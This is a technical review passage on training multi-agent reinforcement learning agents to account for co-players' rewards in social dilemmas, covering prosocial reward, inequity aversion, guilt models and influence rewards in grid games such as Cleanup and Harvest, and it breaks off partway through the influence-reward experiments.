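# Training agents to account for their effects on others' rewards in social dilemmas

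## Social dilemmas that unfold over time, and why self-interested learners fail in them

In a social dilemma, the choices that are best for each participant individually leave everyone worse off than cooperation would have. The usual example is a shared fishery, where each boat gains from a bigger catch but the stock collapses if every boat takes one. Economists, biologists and political scientists studied such problems long before computer scientists did, mostly in people or animals. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the participants are programs. Each one tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. When several such agents share an environment and each learns only from its own reward, they often all end up with less reward than if they had cooperated.

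Researchers have responded by changing the training so that an agent takes some account of how its actions affect its co-players, the other agents in the same game. Several methods do this, and they fix different problems, so it helps to specify what goes wrong without them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and what it leaves out

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the co-player's second.

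| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, a player gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0.

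Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give a general test for whether a game is a social dilemma. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R or P > S, or both. The condition on 2R rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is the "greed" motive, since a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. P > S is the "fear" motive, since defecting is the safer reply to a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) meets all of these conditions and so has both motives. Other dilemmas have only one. The Stag Hunt (T = 3, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), for example,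 has only fear, so a player who was sure its partner would cooperate would do best to cooperate too.

Cooperating in a payoff table is a single choice, but fishing sustainably takes a season of decisions, none of which is cooperative on its own. Leibo and colleagues conclude that cooperativeness is a property of policies, the rules an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and they study the dilemma in a setting where agents must learn these rules.

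That setting is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function for each agent:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

The transition function P gives the probability of each next state s′ once all N agents have acted in state s. The reward function r_i gives agent i's reward for that step. Both depend on everyone's actions, so an agent can help or harm a co-player in two ways. It can change the co-player's reward at the same step as the action (an immediate effect), or it can change the state so that the co-player's reward differs only at later steps (a delayed effect).

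A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ gives the probability that agent i takes action a_i when it observes o_i, typically a small window of the map around it. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$G_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. The value function is the return an agent can expect from a given state when all agents follow their policies π:

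$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,G_i \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The Q-function, $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same expectation with the action taken in that first state fixed as well.

The definition of a social dilemma extends to Markov games with little change. Leibo and colleagues take a Markov game and two disjoint sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. R becomes each agent's long-run value when both follow cooperative policies, and P the value when both follow defecting ones. T is the value of a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and S is the value of a cooperative policy against a defecting one. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if there are states from which these four values satisfy the inequalities above.

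Researchers have to choose a rule for sorting policies into the two sets. In the game Gathering, two agents pick apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies for this game by how often they fired the beam. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful, which produced peaceful policies, and others where apples were scarce, which produced aggressive ones. They then played these policies against each other to fill in the payoff table. Most of the dilemmas they found this way were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

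Leibo and colleagues also found Prisoner's Dilemmas in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The researchers suggest that this is because defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, where agents must hit a moving rival with a beam, while cooperating is the harder skill in Wolfpack, where agents must learn to hunt together. A payoff table leaves out these differences in how hard each policy is to learn.

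For more than two players, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with two curves, which show the average payoffs to cooperators and to defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Full cooperation must give a higher payoff than either full defection or being exploited. Defectors must also get a higher average payoff than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases. The paper calls a sequential social dilemma *intertemporal* if defection is best in the short run. That is, whatever policies the other players follow, the policy with the highest return over the next k steps is a defecting one for every sufficiently small k.

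### Four test games

Most of the evidence on training methods comes from a handful of small grid games. Four of them cover the range.

In **Cleanup**, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from a field. Waste slowly builds up in a nearby body of water, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, until none grow. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, five agents start with the water already past that point, so no apples grow until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the cleaner away from the field. The resulting apples appear later in the field, where any agent nearby can collect them.

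**Harvest** has apples worth 1 and no river. An apple regrows only if others remain close by. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch kills the patch for the rest of the episode. Here cooperation consists of holding back. It is also fragile: Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of such games built for fast training, found that in an open map a single defector was enough to hurt everyone else's returns severely. (In the Hughes versions of both games an agent can also fine another by 50, at a cost of 1 to itself.)

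The **Coin Game** has no delay between a selfish action and the harm it does. Coins of two colours, one for each of two players, appear on a board, and a player gets 1 point for taking any coin. If the coin is the co-player's colour, the co-player immediately loses 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents on a 5 × 5 board, some for their own score and some for the sum of both. The agents trained on the sum left each other's coins alone and scored 68 each. The selfish pairs took coins of either colour and scored 2 each. If the colours are equally common, a selfish player gains 1 point per coin and the other player loses 1 on average, so two such players should each score about zero.

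The other differences that Lerer and Peysakhovich report imply that a selfish agent matched with a cooperative one earned about 109 and left its partner with about −56. T, R, P and S therefore come to 109, 68, 2 and −56, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma spread over hundreds of steps. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) likewise describes the game's reward structure as like that of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Guo and colleagues trained their own policies and found the fear motive in this game but no greed. That is odd, since an extra coin always adds 1. However, empirical payoffs depend on the policies trained, and their selfish agents may have been worse at collecting coins.

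**Escape Room** comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). Agents start in one position and can move to a lever or to a door. The door opens only while a set number of agents pull the lever, and an agent that goes through it receives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for walking to a closed door. The best possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed. If every agent stayed at the lever, nobody would leave, so the good outcome requires the agents to take different roles, in which whoever pulls the lever takes the whole loss and whoever goes through the door gets the whole gain.

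| Game | What the selfish choice brings the agent | What it does to co-players | When they feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | More time among the apples, at 1 each | Waste builds up and fewer apples grow | Later |
| Harvest | 1 for an apple from a thin patch | The patch regrows slowly or never | Later |
| Coin Game | 1 for a coin of the wrong colour | The owner of that colour loses 2 | Same step |
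| Escape Room | It saves the cost of 1 | A co-player at the door misses out on 10 | Same step, or once the co-player reaches the door |

Guo and colleagues rate their games by how far the consequences of a decision reach. This divides the games in the same way, with Coins rated low and Harvest and Clean Up rated high.

### What independent learners do in these games

An independent learner trains only on its own extrinsic reward, the reward that the game itself pays, and treats its co-players as part of the environment. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack were of this kind. After each step, an agent that took action a in state s, received r_i and arrived in state s′ adjusts its estimate of the Q-function:

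$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here α is the learning rate. Every quantity on the right-hand side is specific to agent i, so the update does not include the co-players' rewards. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, but an independent learner that uses one still evaluates its actions only by its own return.

Self-interested learners do poorly in all four games. Guo and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train agents on either individual rewards or a common reward, in which every agent receives the group's total. The mean return was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with the common reward in Coins, 67 and 420 in the open version of Harvest, and 0 and 970 in Cleanup with seven agents. Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a different algorithm, and these also failed to find good outcomes in either Cleanup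 or Harvest. In Escape Room, the independent learners trained by Yang and colleagues either stayed where they were or walked to a door that nobody was opening, and the group's total return was negative.

Self-interested learners fail to different degrees. On small Cleanup maps, Yang and colleagues saw independent learners discover cleaning, but the agents then competed for the apples instead of settling into a useful division of labour. The zero result in the larger game is probably due partly to the number of cleaners needed. Guo and colleagues found that apples grow only when at least three agents clean, so a lone agent that happens to try cleaning gains nothing and has no reason to try again.

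### Two causes that are easy to run together

Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles to cooperation in intertemporal dilemmas. The first is collective action, which requires agents to arrive together at policies that none of them gains by adopting alone. The second is temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action led to a present reward. These obstacles arise because the harm from a selfish act may fall on someone else, or may reach the agent so late that it never learns the connection.

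The Coin Game shows the first cause almost in isolation. When an agent takes its co-player's coin, the co-player immediately loses 2, but the agent's update includes only its own gain of 1. Better foresight would not help, because the agent already estimates correctly that taking the coin gives it more reward.

The loss could return to the thief only through retaliation, which independent learners rarely learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a policy based only on the current board has no record of who stole what, so it cannot retaliate. Adding memory makes retaliation possible, but mutual defection remains stable, and agents learning against each other can easily settle into it.

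An agent alone on the Harvest map faces only the second cause. It bears the full loss of every apple, so there is no social dilemma. It can still strip the patches bare, because each apple gives a reward immediately and the shortage comes later. An empty square with one apple beside it has a 0.005 chance of regrowing its apple at each step, so regrowth takes 200 steps on average. With γ at 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 0.13 of an immediate one. The larger difficulty is learning, because the agent takes 200 other actions in that time and must then trace a missing apple back to one earlier action.

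With four co-players on the map, both causes act on the same apple. The agent can now expect only a fifth of it, which reduces its value to the agent from 0.13 to less than 0.03, and the co-players have added 800 actions to the history. The co-players are also learning, which leads to what Du and colleagues describe as non-stationarity, meaning that whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others. An agent that finds fewer apples than before cannot easily tell whether the cause is its own greed, its neighbours' greed or its neighbours' growing skill.

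The evidence is against patience as a general remedy for the second cause. When Leibo and colleagues raised the discount factor, so that agents gave more weight to future rewards, the agents defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, the likely reason is that removing a rival brings no immediate reward but lets the agent collect apples undisturbed afterwards, so a far-sighted selfish agent has more reason to do it. Looking further ahead helps the group only where the harm eventually affects the agent that caused it.

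A common reward addresses the first cause directly, since every loss to a co-player becomes a loss to the agent. The gains in *SocialJax* show how much this helps. But a common reward does not address delay, and it makes credit assignment harder in another way because, as Du and colleagues explain, agents cannot tell from a single shared number whose action earned it. Yang and colleagues also argue that training on a global reward scales badly to large populations and that self-interested parties may refuse to adopt it. Hughes and colleagues add that the group's rewards may be private. These problems motivate the use of signals that add to each agent's own reward rather than replace it.

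### What an agent could take into account

There are four different things such a signal might track, and one stolen coin is enough to tell them apart.

The first is what the co-player *receives*, here −2. Training can add co-players' rewards to the agent's own, or penalise differences between them, as Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion does. The −2 then counts against the agent whether or not the agent caused it.

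Training can instead reward an agent for changing what its co-player does. For example, if the agent takes the coin its co-player was heading for, the co-player may turn towards another. But the size of that change doesn't show whether the co-player is better or worse off.

A narrower question is how the agent's own action *changed* the co-player's reward, which requires a comparison. The co-player got −2. If the agent had walked past, the co-player would have got 0 at that step and perhaps 1 soon afterwards from picking up the coin itself. Because the agent did not walk past, it has to estimate what the co-player would have got, and the estimated effect depends on which alternative action it compares with and how many steps ahead it looks.

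Finally, an agent can affect what its co-player *learns*. After many games against a thief, the co-player may start stealing too, and this change would not be visible in the record of any single game. Yang and colleagues use Escape Room to show why this effect needs separate treatment. Suppose one agent can give another a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. The reward doesn't change the recipient's behaviour until the recipient has learned from it, which generally takes many updates over several episodes. An ordinary learner adds up its rewards within one episode, so the agent that gave the reward may never see any return on it.

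## Rewarding agents for what others receive

The most direct way to make an agent consider its co-players is to add their rewards to its own, so that stealing a coin also reduces the thief's reward. Researchers do this with a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how co-players fare. The three standard terms come from economics and psychology, and each defines a good outcome differently.

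### Prosocial reward, social value orientation and inequity aversion

*Prosocial reward* is the simplest. The agent gets its own reward plus a weight w times the average reward of its co-players:

$$u_i = r_i + w\,\bar r_{-i}$$

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) writes the two-player version as (1 − α) times the agent's own reward plus α times its partner's. This is the same preference with w = α/(1 − α). The experiments went no higher than α = 0.5, where both rewards count equally, because up to that point an agent gives up some of its own reward only if the total rises.

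In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, consider a prosocial agent that adds w times its partner's reward to its own. Facing a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. Any weight above 2/3 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. A selfish partner still earns more by defecting, however, and can exploit the agent's cooperation.

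*Social value orientation* gives the agent a target for how reward should divide between itself and the others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turn the actual division into an angle and subtract a penalty for missing the target:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta_i\big|$$

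A target of 0° means the agent wants everything for itself, 45° that it wants to earn what the others earn on average, and 90° that it wants everything to go to them. Only the ratio between its reward and their average matters, so 1 apple each and 100 apples each both give 45°. Some researchers also use the same name for a plain weighted sum. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, for example, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) multiply the agent's own reward by the cosine of the angle and the others' average by the sine, then add the results. This is a form of prosocial reward.

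*Inequity aversion* penalises differences. Hughes and colleagues took it from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which has one penalty for being behind others (weight α) and another for being ahead (weight β). The original model applies to a single round of payoffs. In a game with many steps, two agents who take turns eating apples would look unequal at every step, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade with time:

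$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

Here λ sets how fast old rewards fade. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would count for half its value after about 14 steps.

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator leaves the agent 5 ahead, so a β above 0.4 makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator. But two defectors also receive equal rewards, so they incur no penalty. An agent that starts cooperating alone falls behind, and the penalty for this leaves it with less reward than a selfish agent would get from the same outcome. Inequity aversion therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. An orientation of 45° has the same problem. Prosocial reward does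 not, because it depends on how much others receive and not only on how that compares with what the agent receives.

### Inequity aversion as an early warning

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, in experiments that made social preferences a standard tool for these games. Each agent saw a 15 × 15 window of the map and every player's smoothed reward, and could fine the others. Their results were strongest with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

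The two aversions helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups averse to being ahead reached a high collective return, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. Nearly the whole group had to share this aversion, because selfish agents could easily exploit those that had it. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with it was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Aversion to being ahead produced only a small improvement in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

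That single agent policed the others. With α = 5 and four co-players, a rival whose running total is 4 apples higher lowers the agent's reward by 5 at every step, so giving up 1 to fine the rival is worthwhile. Agents that stripped the patches got ahead, were fined and learned to hold back, but the group lost a large amount of reward to the fines. In Cleanup, fining a free-rider doesn't teach it to clean, but an agent penalized for being ahead soon learns that cleaning closes the gap, because it grows apples for others to eat.

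Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". Stripping a patch does its damage later, but it puts the greedy agent ahead immediately. A penalty on that lead, or a fine from an envious neighbour, therefore arrives soon after the greedy action. To test this, the researchers delayed the inequity penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that inequality is the right thing to measure, since almost any useful training signal would lose value if it came late.

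The warning can also be false. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues re-tested inequity aversion with a newer learning algorithm to compare it with their own method, which is for agents that cannot see others' rewards. In Clean Up, agents with a strong penalty on being ahead harvested no apples in any of the tuning runs. The researchers think this happened because the rewards were smoothed, which makes an agent that has just eaten appear far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In their seven-agent Commons Harvest, the inequity-averse agents nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total was −1,935. Fines had sustained cooperation in Harvest in 2018, but here they were the main danger. The maps, group sizes and algorithms differed from those used in 2018, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the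 2018 result depends on a delicate balance of penalties.

### More reward, unevenly shared

Terms that favour others' rewards outright tend to raise the total more reliably. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests how strong they need to be by letting each agent keep a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among its co-players. The agents first learn to be selfish, and s is then lowered in stages to find when the group switches to cooperation. In one of the seven-agent games, the group earned 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, with no further gain below that. At 0.29 an agent still values its own reward about two and a half times as much as any one co-player's, so agents can cooperate without being close to impartial.

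A group's total return doesn't show how much each agent earned. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, drawing five agents at a time to play. The agents in a population had either the same target angle or a mix of several. The table gives average group returns and equality, which runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

| Population | Harvest variant: return | Equality | Cleanup: return | Equality |
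|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents aiming for equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup, possibly because equally low earnings meet that target. McKee and colleagues tuned the penalty weight on populations of pure altruists, so it may also have been wrong for the 45° agents. The pure altruists earned much more but split into workers and takers. All of them aimed to leave the apples to others, but someone had to eat them, and a few agents specialised in doing so. Mixed populations largely avoided this split in Cleanup and also earned the most there.

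Mohamed and colleagues found the same split with prosocial reward. Their most productive Clean Up group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing for the entire run, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Prosocial reward does not penalize this inequality, because an apple adds the same amount to the group's total whoever eats it.

An obvious response is to combine the two kinds of preference. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper formatted for a 2022 conference but posted in July 2026, do this with a formula that economists use for goods that substitute imperfectly for each other:

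$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

R is the return from the current step onwards, so the agent learns from what followed its action, not from past rewards. A lower α means more altruism. At ρ = 1 the formula is a simple weighted sum, and lowering ρ makes unequal returns count for less. The researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup, which penalize inequality strongly. For example, if two agents have 10 to share, an even split is worth 5 to each, while taking all 10 is worth about 0.02 and giving it all away is worth about 1.7.

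Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. With their method, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity aversion. Pairs trained on their average reward never both cleaned. They cleaned almost as much in total as pairs trained with the new method, but earned 42% less because one agent did all the cleaning. With a reliable beam, the new method's advantage over inequity aversion shrank to six runs against three.

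Varying altruism and fairness separately showed that their effects were fairly distinct. More altruism produced more cleaning, though extreme altruism brought back inequality. More fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total. In Harvest, altruism accounted for nearly all of the effect because returns were already close to equal. Most of these results are for two agents, and with only one co-player it is always clear whose reward has changed.

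### Reward that the agent did not cause

The doubt is serious with more co-players. All of these terms depend on the level of others' rewards, regardless of who or what produced those rewards. If a co-player across the map finds a full patch of apples, a prosocial agent gets a bonus for whatever it was doing at the time.

Suppose an agent with four co-players can eat an apple or leave it for a neighbour. Leaving it raises the neighbour's reward over the next stretch of play by 1 on average and doesn't affect the other three co-players' rewards. Each co-player's reward also varies independently for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2.

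An agent that watched only the neighbour would need to detect a difference of 1 against noise with a standard deviation of 2. A prosocial agent adds up all four rewards. The difference is still 1, but the variances add (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16), so the standard deviation rises to 4. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, the first agent would have to try each action 32 times and the prosocial agent 128 times. Averaging the rewards instead of summing them doesn't help, since it divides the difference and the noise by the same number. The number of tries grows in proportion to the number of co-players, even though the agent affects only one of them.

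This noise cancels out in the long run because the other three co-players earn the same on average whichever action the agent takes. Their rewards slow learning but don't change which action is best. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what co-players would have received anyway, can reduce the noise.

The problem is worse with inequity aversion, because which penalty applies depends on rewards the agent had no part in. Suppose the agent gives its neighbour an extra 1. If the agent was ahead, its penalty at that step falls by β/4. If the neighbour was ahead after a lucky run, the penalty rises by α/4. For an agent with both of Hughes and colleagues' preferred weights, the same action would reduce the penalty by 0.0125 in the first case and increase it by 1.25 in the second. More experience will not average out this difference, because it is part of what the agent is learning to maximise.

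Peysakhovich and Lerer warned in 2017 that the noise in prosocial rewards would slow learning where an agent has only a weak influence on others' payoffs, and Wei and colleagues list the same limitation. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for teams that share one reward. For a given history and set of actions, the variance of an agent's policy update is proportional to the variance that its teammates' contributions add to the estimate of how well its action turned out. A prosocial agent that weights everyone's rewards equally is in much the same position. The proof doesn't establish how much this hinders learning in practice, and the successes above show that five or seven agents can often learn despite the noise.

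### Agents with unequal roles

Sometimes nobody's behaviour caused the gap in rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Comparing the raw sentences makes the defector look like the victim, and an inequity-averse cooperator would incur a penalty for being ahead.

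Demir and colleagues built the same kind of asymmetry into Harvest. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5, and any agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. Inequity aversion and a 45° social value orientation both gave the low earners a reason to defect. Under inequity aversion, they were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Under the social value orientation, they stayed active but aimed their beams at the high earners, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap.

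The researchers made three changes. They rescaled each agent's smoothed reward so that its lowest value so far is 0 and its highest is 1, which compares agents by how well each is doing relative to its own range. For the two prisoners, this puts the defector at 1 and the cooperator at 0. They also gave agents with more power over the game a larger social weight, chosen by hand. Finally, they replaced the global view of everyone's rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they can see each other.

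With all three changes, the targeted firing stopped and both groups harvested more sustainably. In a version of the Coin Game where one player earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, independent learners took coins of either colour and averaged about zero reward, while agents with the modified inequity aversion learned to collect only coins of their own colour. The main comparisons apply all the changes together, so it is hard to say which one matters most.

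Rescaling helps by correcting for an unfair starting point, but it doesn't distinguish a co-player that the agent has harmed from one that has had a bad run, because both players' rewards are low relative to their own range.

### Whether artificial guilt tracks harm

Hughes and colleagues call their penalty for being ahead a simple model of guilt. This is a strange use of the word, because people can be ahead of others without doing anything wrong. Work outside reinforcement learning stays closer to the ordinary meaning. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) simulates how guilt could spread through a population. An agent's guilt comes from its own defection, regardless of its wealth relative to others, and when that guilt passes a threshold, the agent punishes itself and changes its behaviour.

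Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, bring this narrower idea into the training of agents. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff for both and a lottery, which then draws a high or low prize separately for each of them. The agent that chose receives

$$u = r_{\text{own}} - w\,\max(0,\; m - r_{\text{partner}}) \quad \text{if it chose the lottery,}$$

where m is the lottery's average prize, and simply its own payoff if it chose the safe option. The agent therefore feels no guilt for being richer than its partner, or for a bad result that followed the partner's own choice. The penalty tracks the agent's responsibility for a poor outcome, which is much closer to harm caused than to inequality.

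The guilt penalty makes the agent cautious on its partner's behalf. The two prizes lie about 15 above and below the average, so a lottery leaves the partner about 15 below the average half the time. At a weight of 1.118, the expected penalty is about 8.4, and the agent should take the lottery only if it beats the safe payoff by at least that much. Agents with this weight chose the safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the same situation and 10% for agents without guilt.

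Mehta and Shah estimated the guilt weight from data on how 40 people's happiness changed after their choices, and they argue that calibrating guilt to humans makes agents behave more like us. The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt. A weight of 1 gave a safe rate of 40%, but each weight had only one training run, so the difference between weights may be due to chance.

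Even this form does not measure harm, because it compares the partner's prize with the lottery's average instead of the safe payoff the agent turned down. Suppose the safe option pays 10 and the lottery pays 30 or 14. A partner who draws 14 is 4 better off than if the agent had played safe, yet the agent is penalized because 14 is 8 below the lottery's average. If the safe option pays 20 and the lottery pays 18 or 2, a partner who draws 18 is 2 worse off because of the agent's choice, but the agent receives no penalty because 18 is above the lottery's average.

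## Rewarding influence over what others do

Prosocial reward, social value orientation and inequity aversion all require information about co-players' rewards, but co-players' actions are usually easier to observe. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduces an intrinsic reward that uses only information about actions. An agent receives this *influence reward* when its action changes the probabilities of its co-players' actions, whether the change helps or harms anyone. Groups trained with it still earned more reward in Cleanup and Harvest, though the reason isn't obvious.

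### How to compute influence

Suppose agent i has just acted and co-player j is about to respond. Working out i's influence on j takes four steps:

1. Predict the probability of each of j's possible actions, given what i actually did.
2. Replace i's action with each counterfactual action, meaning each one it could have taken in the same situation, and predict j's probabilities again.
3. Average all of these predictions, including the first, weighting each by the probability that i would choose that action. The average describes how j would behave if it took no account of i.
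4. Measure how far the prediction from step 1 is from the average.

With z standing for everything j observes and remembers at that moment, the influence reward adds this up over all co-players:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_i, z)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_i} p(\tilde a_i \mid z)\, p(a_j \mid \tilde a_i, z)\Big]$$

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all actions a, in nats. It is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The agent trains on a weighted sum of c_i and its extrinsic reward.

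For example, suppose the agent goes left or right with equal chance. After left, the co-player picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. After right, these probabilities swap. The average prediction is therefore 0.5 for each action, and an agent that went left has an influence of

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

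The agent also earns 0.37 for going right. It would earn ln 2, or about 0.69, if it completely controlled the co-player's choice, and 0 if the co-player ignored it. Suppose A takes the co-player to a patch of apples and B takes it to an empty corner. The agent earns 0.37 either way.

The reward also depends on how predictable the agent is. If it goes left 90% of the time, the average prediction for A rises to 0.82. Going right then earns 1.24 nats, but going left earns only 0.025, because the co-player was already behaving as if the agent would go left. An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation earns nothing, since the average and the actual prediction are identical. This is a problem in games like Cleanup, where an agent that reliably cleans whenever the river is dirty gets no influence reward for it, however much its co-players depend on the cleaning.

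Averaging the influence reward over the agent's own choices gives a familiar quantity, the mutual information between the two players' actions. This measures how much knowing one action tells you about the other:

$$I(A_i; A_j \mid z) = \sum_{a_i, a_j} p(a_i, a_j \mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(a_i, a_j \mid z)}{p(a_i \mid z)\,p(a_j \mid z)}$$

If we write the joint probability as p(a_i | z) p(a_j | a_i, z), p(a_i | z) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the KL divergence for each action of i, weighted by how often i takes that action. The mutual information is 0.37 nats in the 50–50 example and about 0.15 nats in the 90–10 example.

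Jaques and colleagues base the reward on the divergence for the particular action taken, so that the agent can learn which of its actions had influence. They expected agents to coordinate better when the mutual information between their actions was high. They also argue that linking agents' actions makes learning less noisy, since a co-player's behaviour varies less once you know what it was responding to. Other measures of divergence worked about as well as KL.

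### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. They searched over training settings and ran the best ones with five random seeds each. In every experiment, they compared the influence agents with two baselines: plain A3C agents, and agents with the same extra information or network parts but no influence reward. The second baseline matters because seeing or predicting what others do could help by itself.

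In the first experiment, some agents were influencers, and the others could see the influencers' actions before choosing their own. Only the influencers could influence others in this way, and the training program computed their influence directly from the co-players' policies. Seeing others' actions helped somewhat, and adding the influence reward eventually helped significantly more in both games. The best Cleanup setting had one influencer and also rewarded the other agents for being influenced, so part of the gain there may come from rewarding agents for attending to each other.

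In one high-scoring Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Co-players that could not see the apple could infer from this movement that there was one, and those at the river could infer from its stillness that none had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this signal to the waggle dance of honeybees. It would save the others wasted trips. But because the influencer moved only to collect apples, it must have done little or none of the unrewarded cleaning.

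In the second experiment, every agent sent one symbol from a small set at each step, and all the others received it at the next step. Each agent had one policy for acting, trained only on extrinsic reward, and another for choosing symbols, trained with the influence reward, which here measured a symbol's effect on a co-player's next action. In Cleanup, the symbol policy worked best when trained without extrinsic reward.

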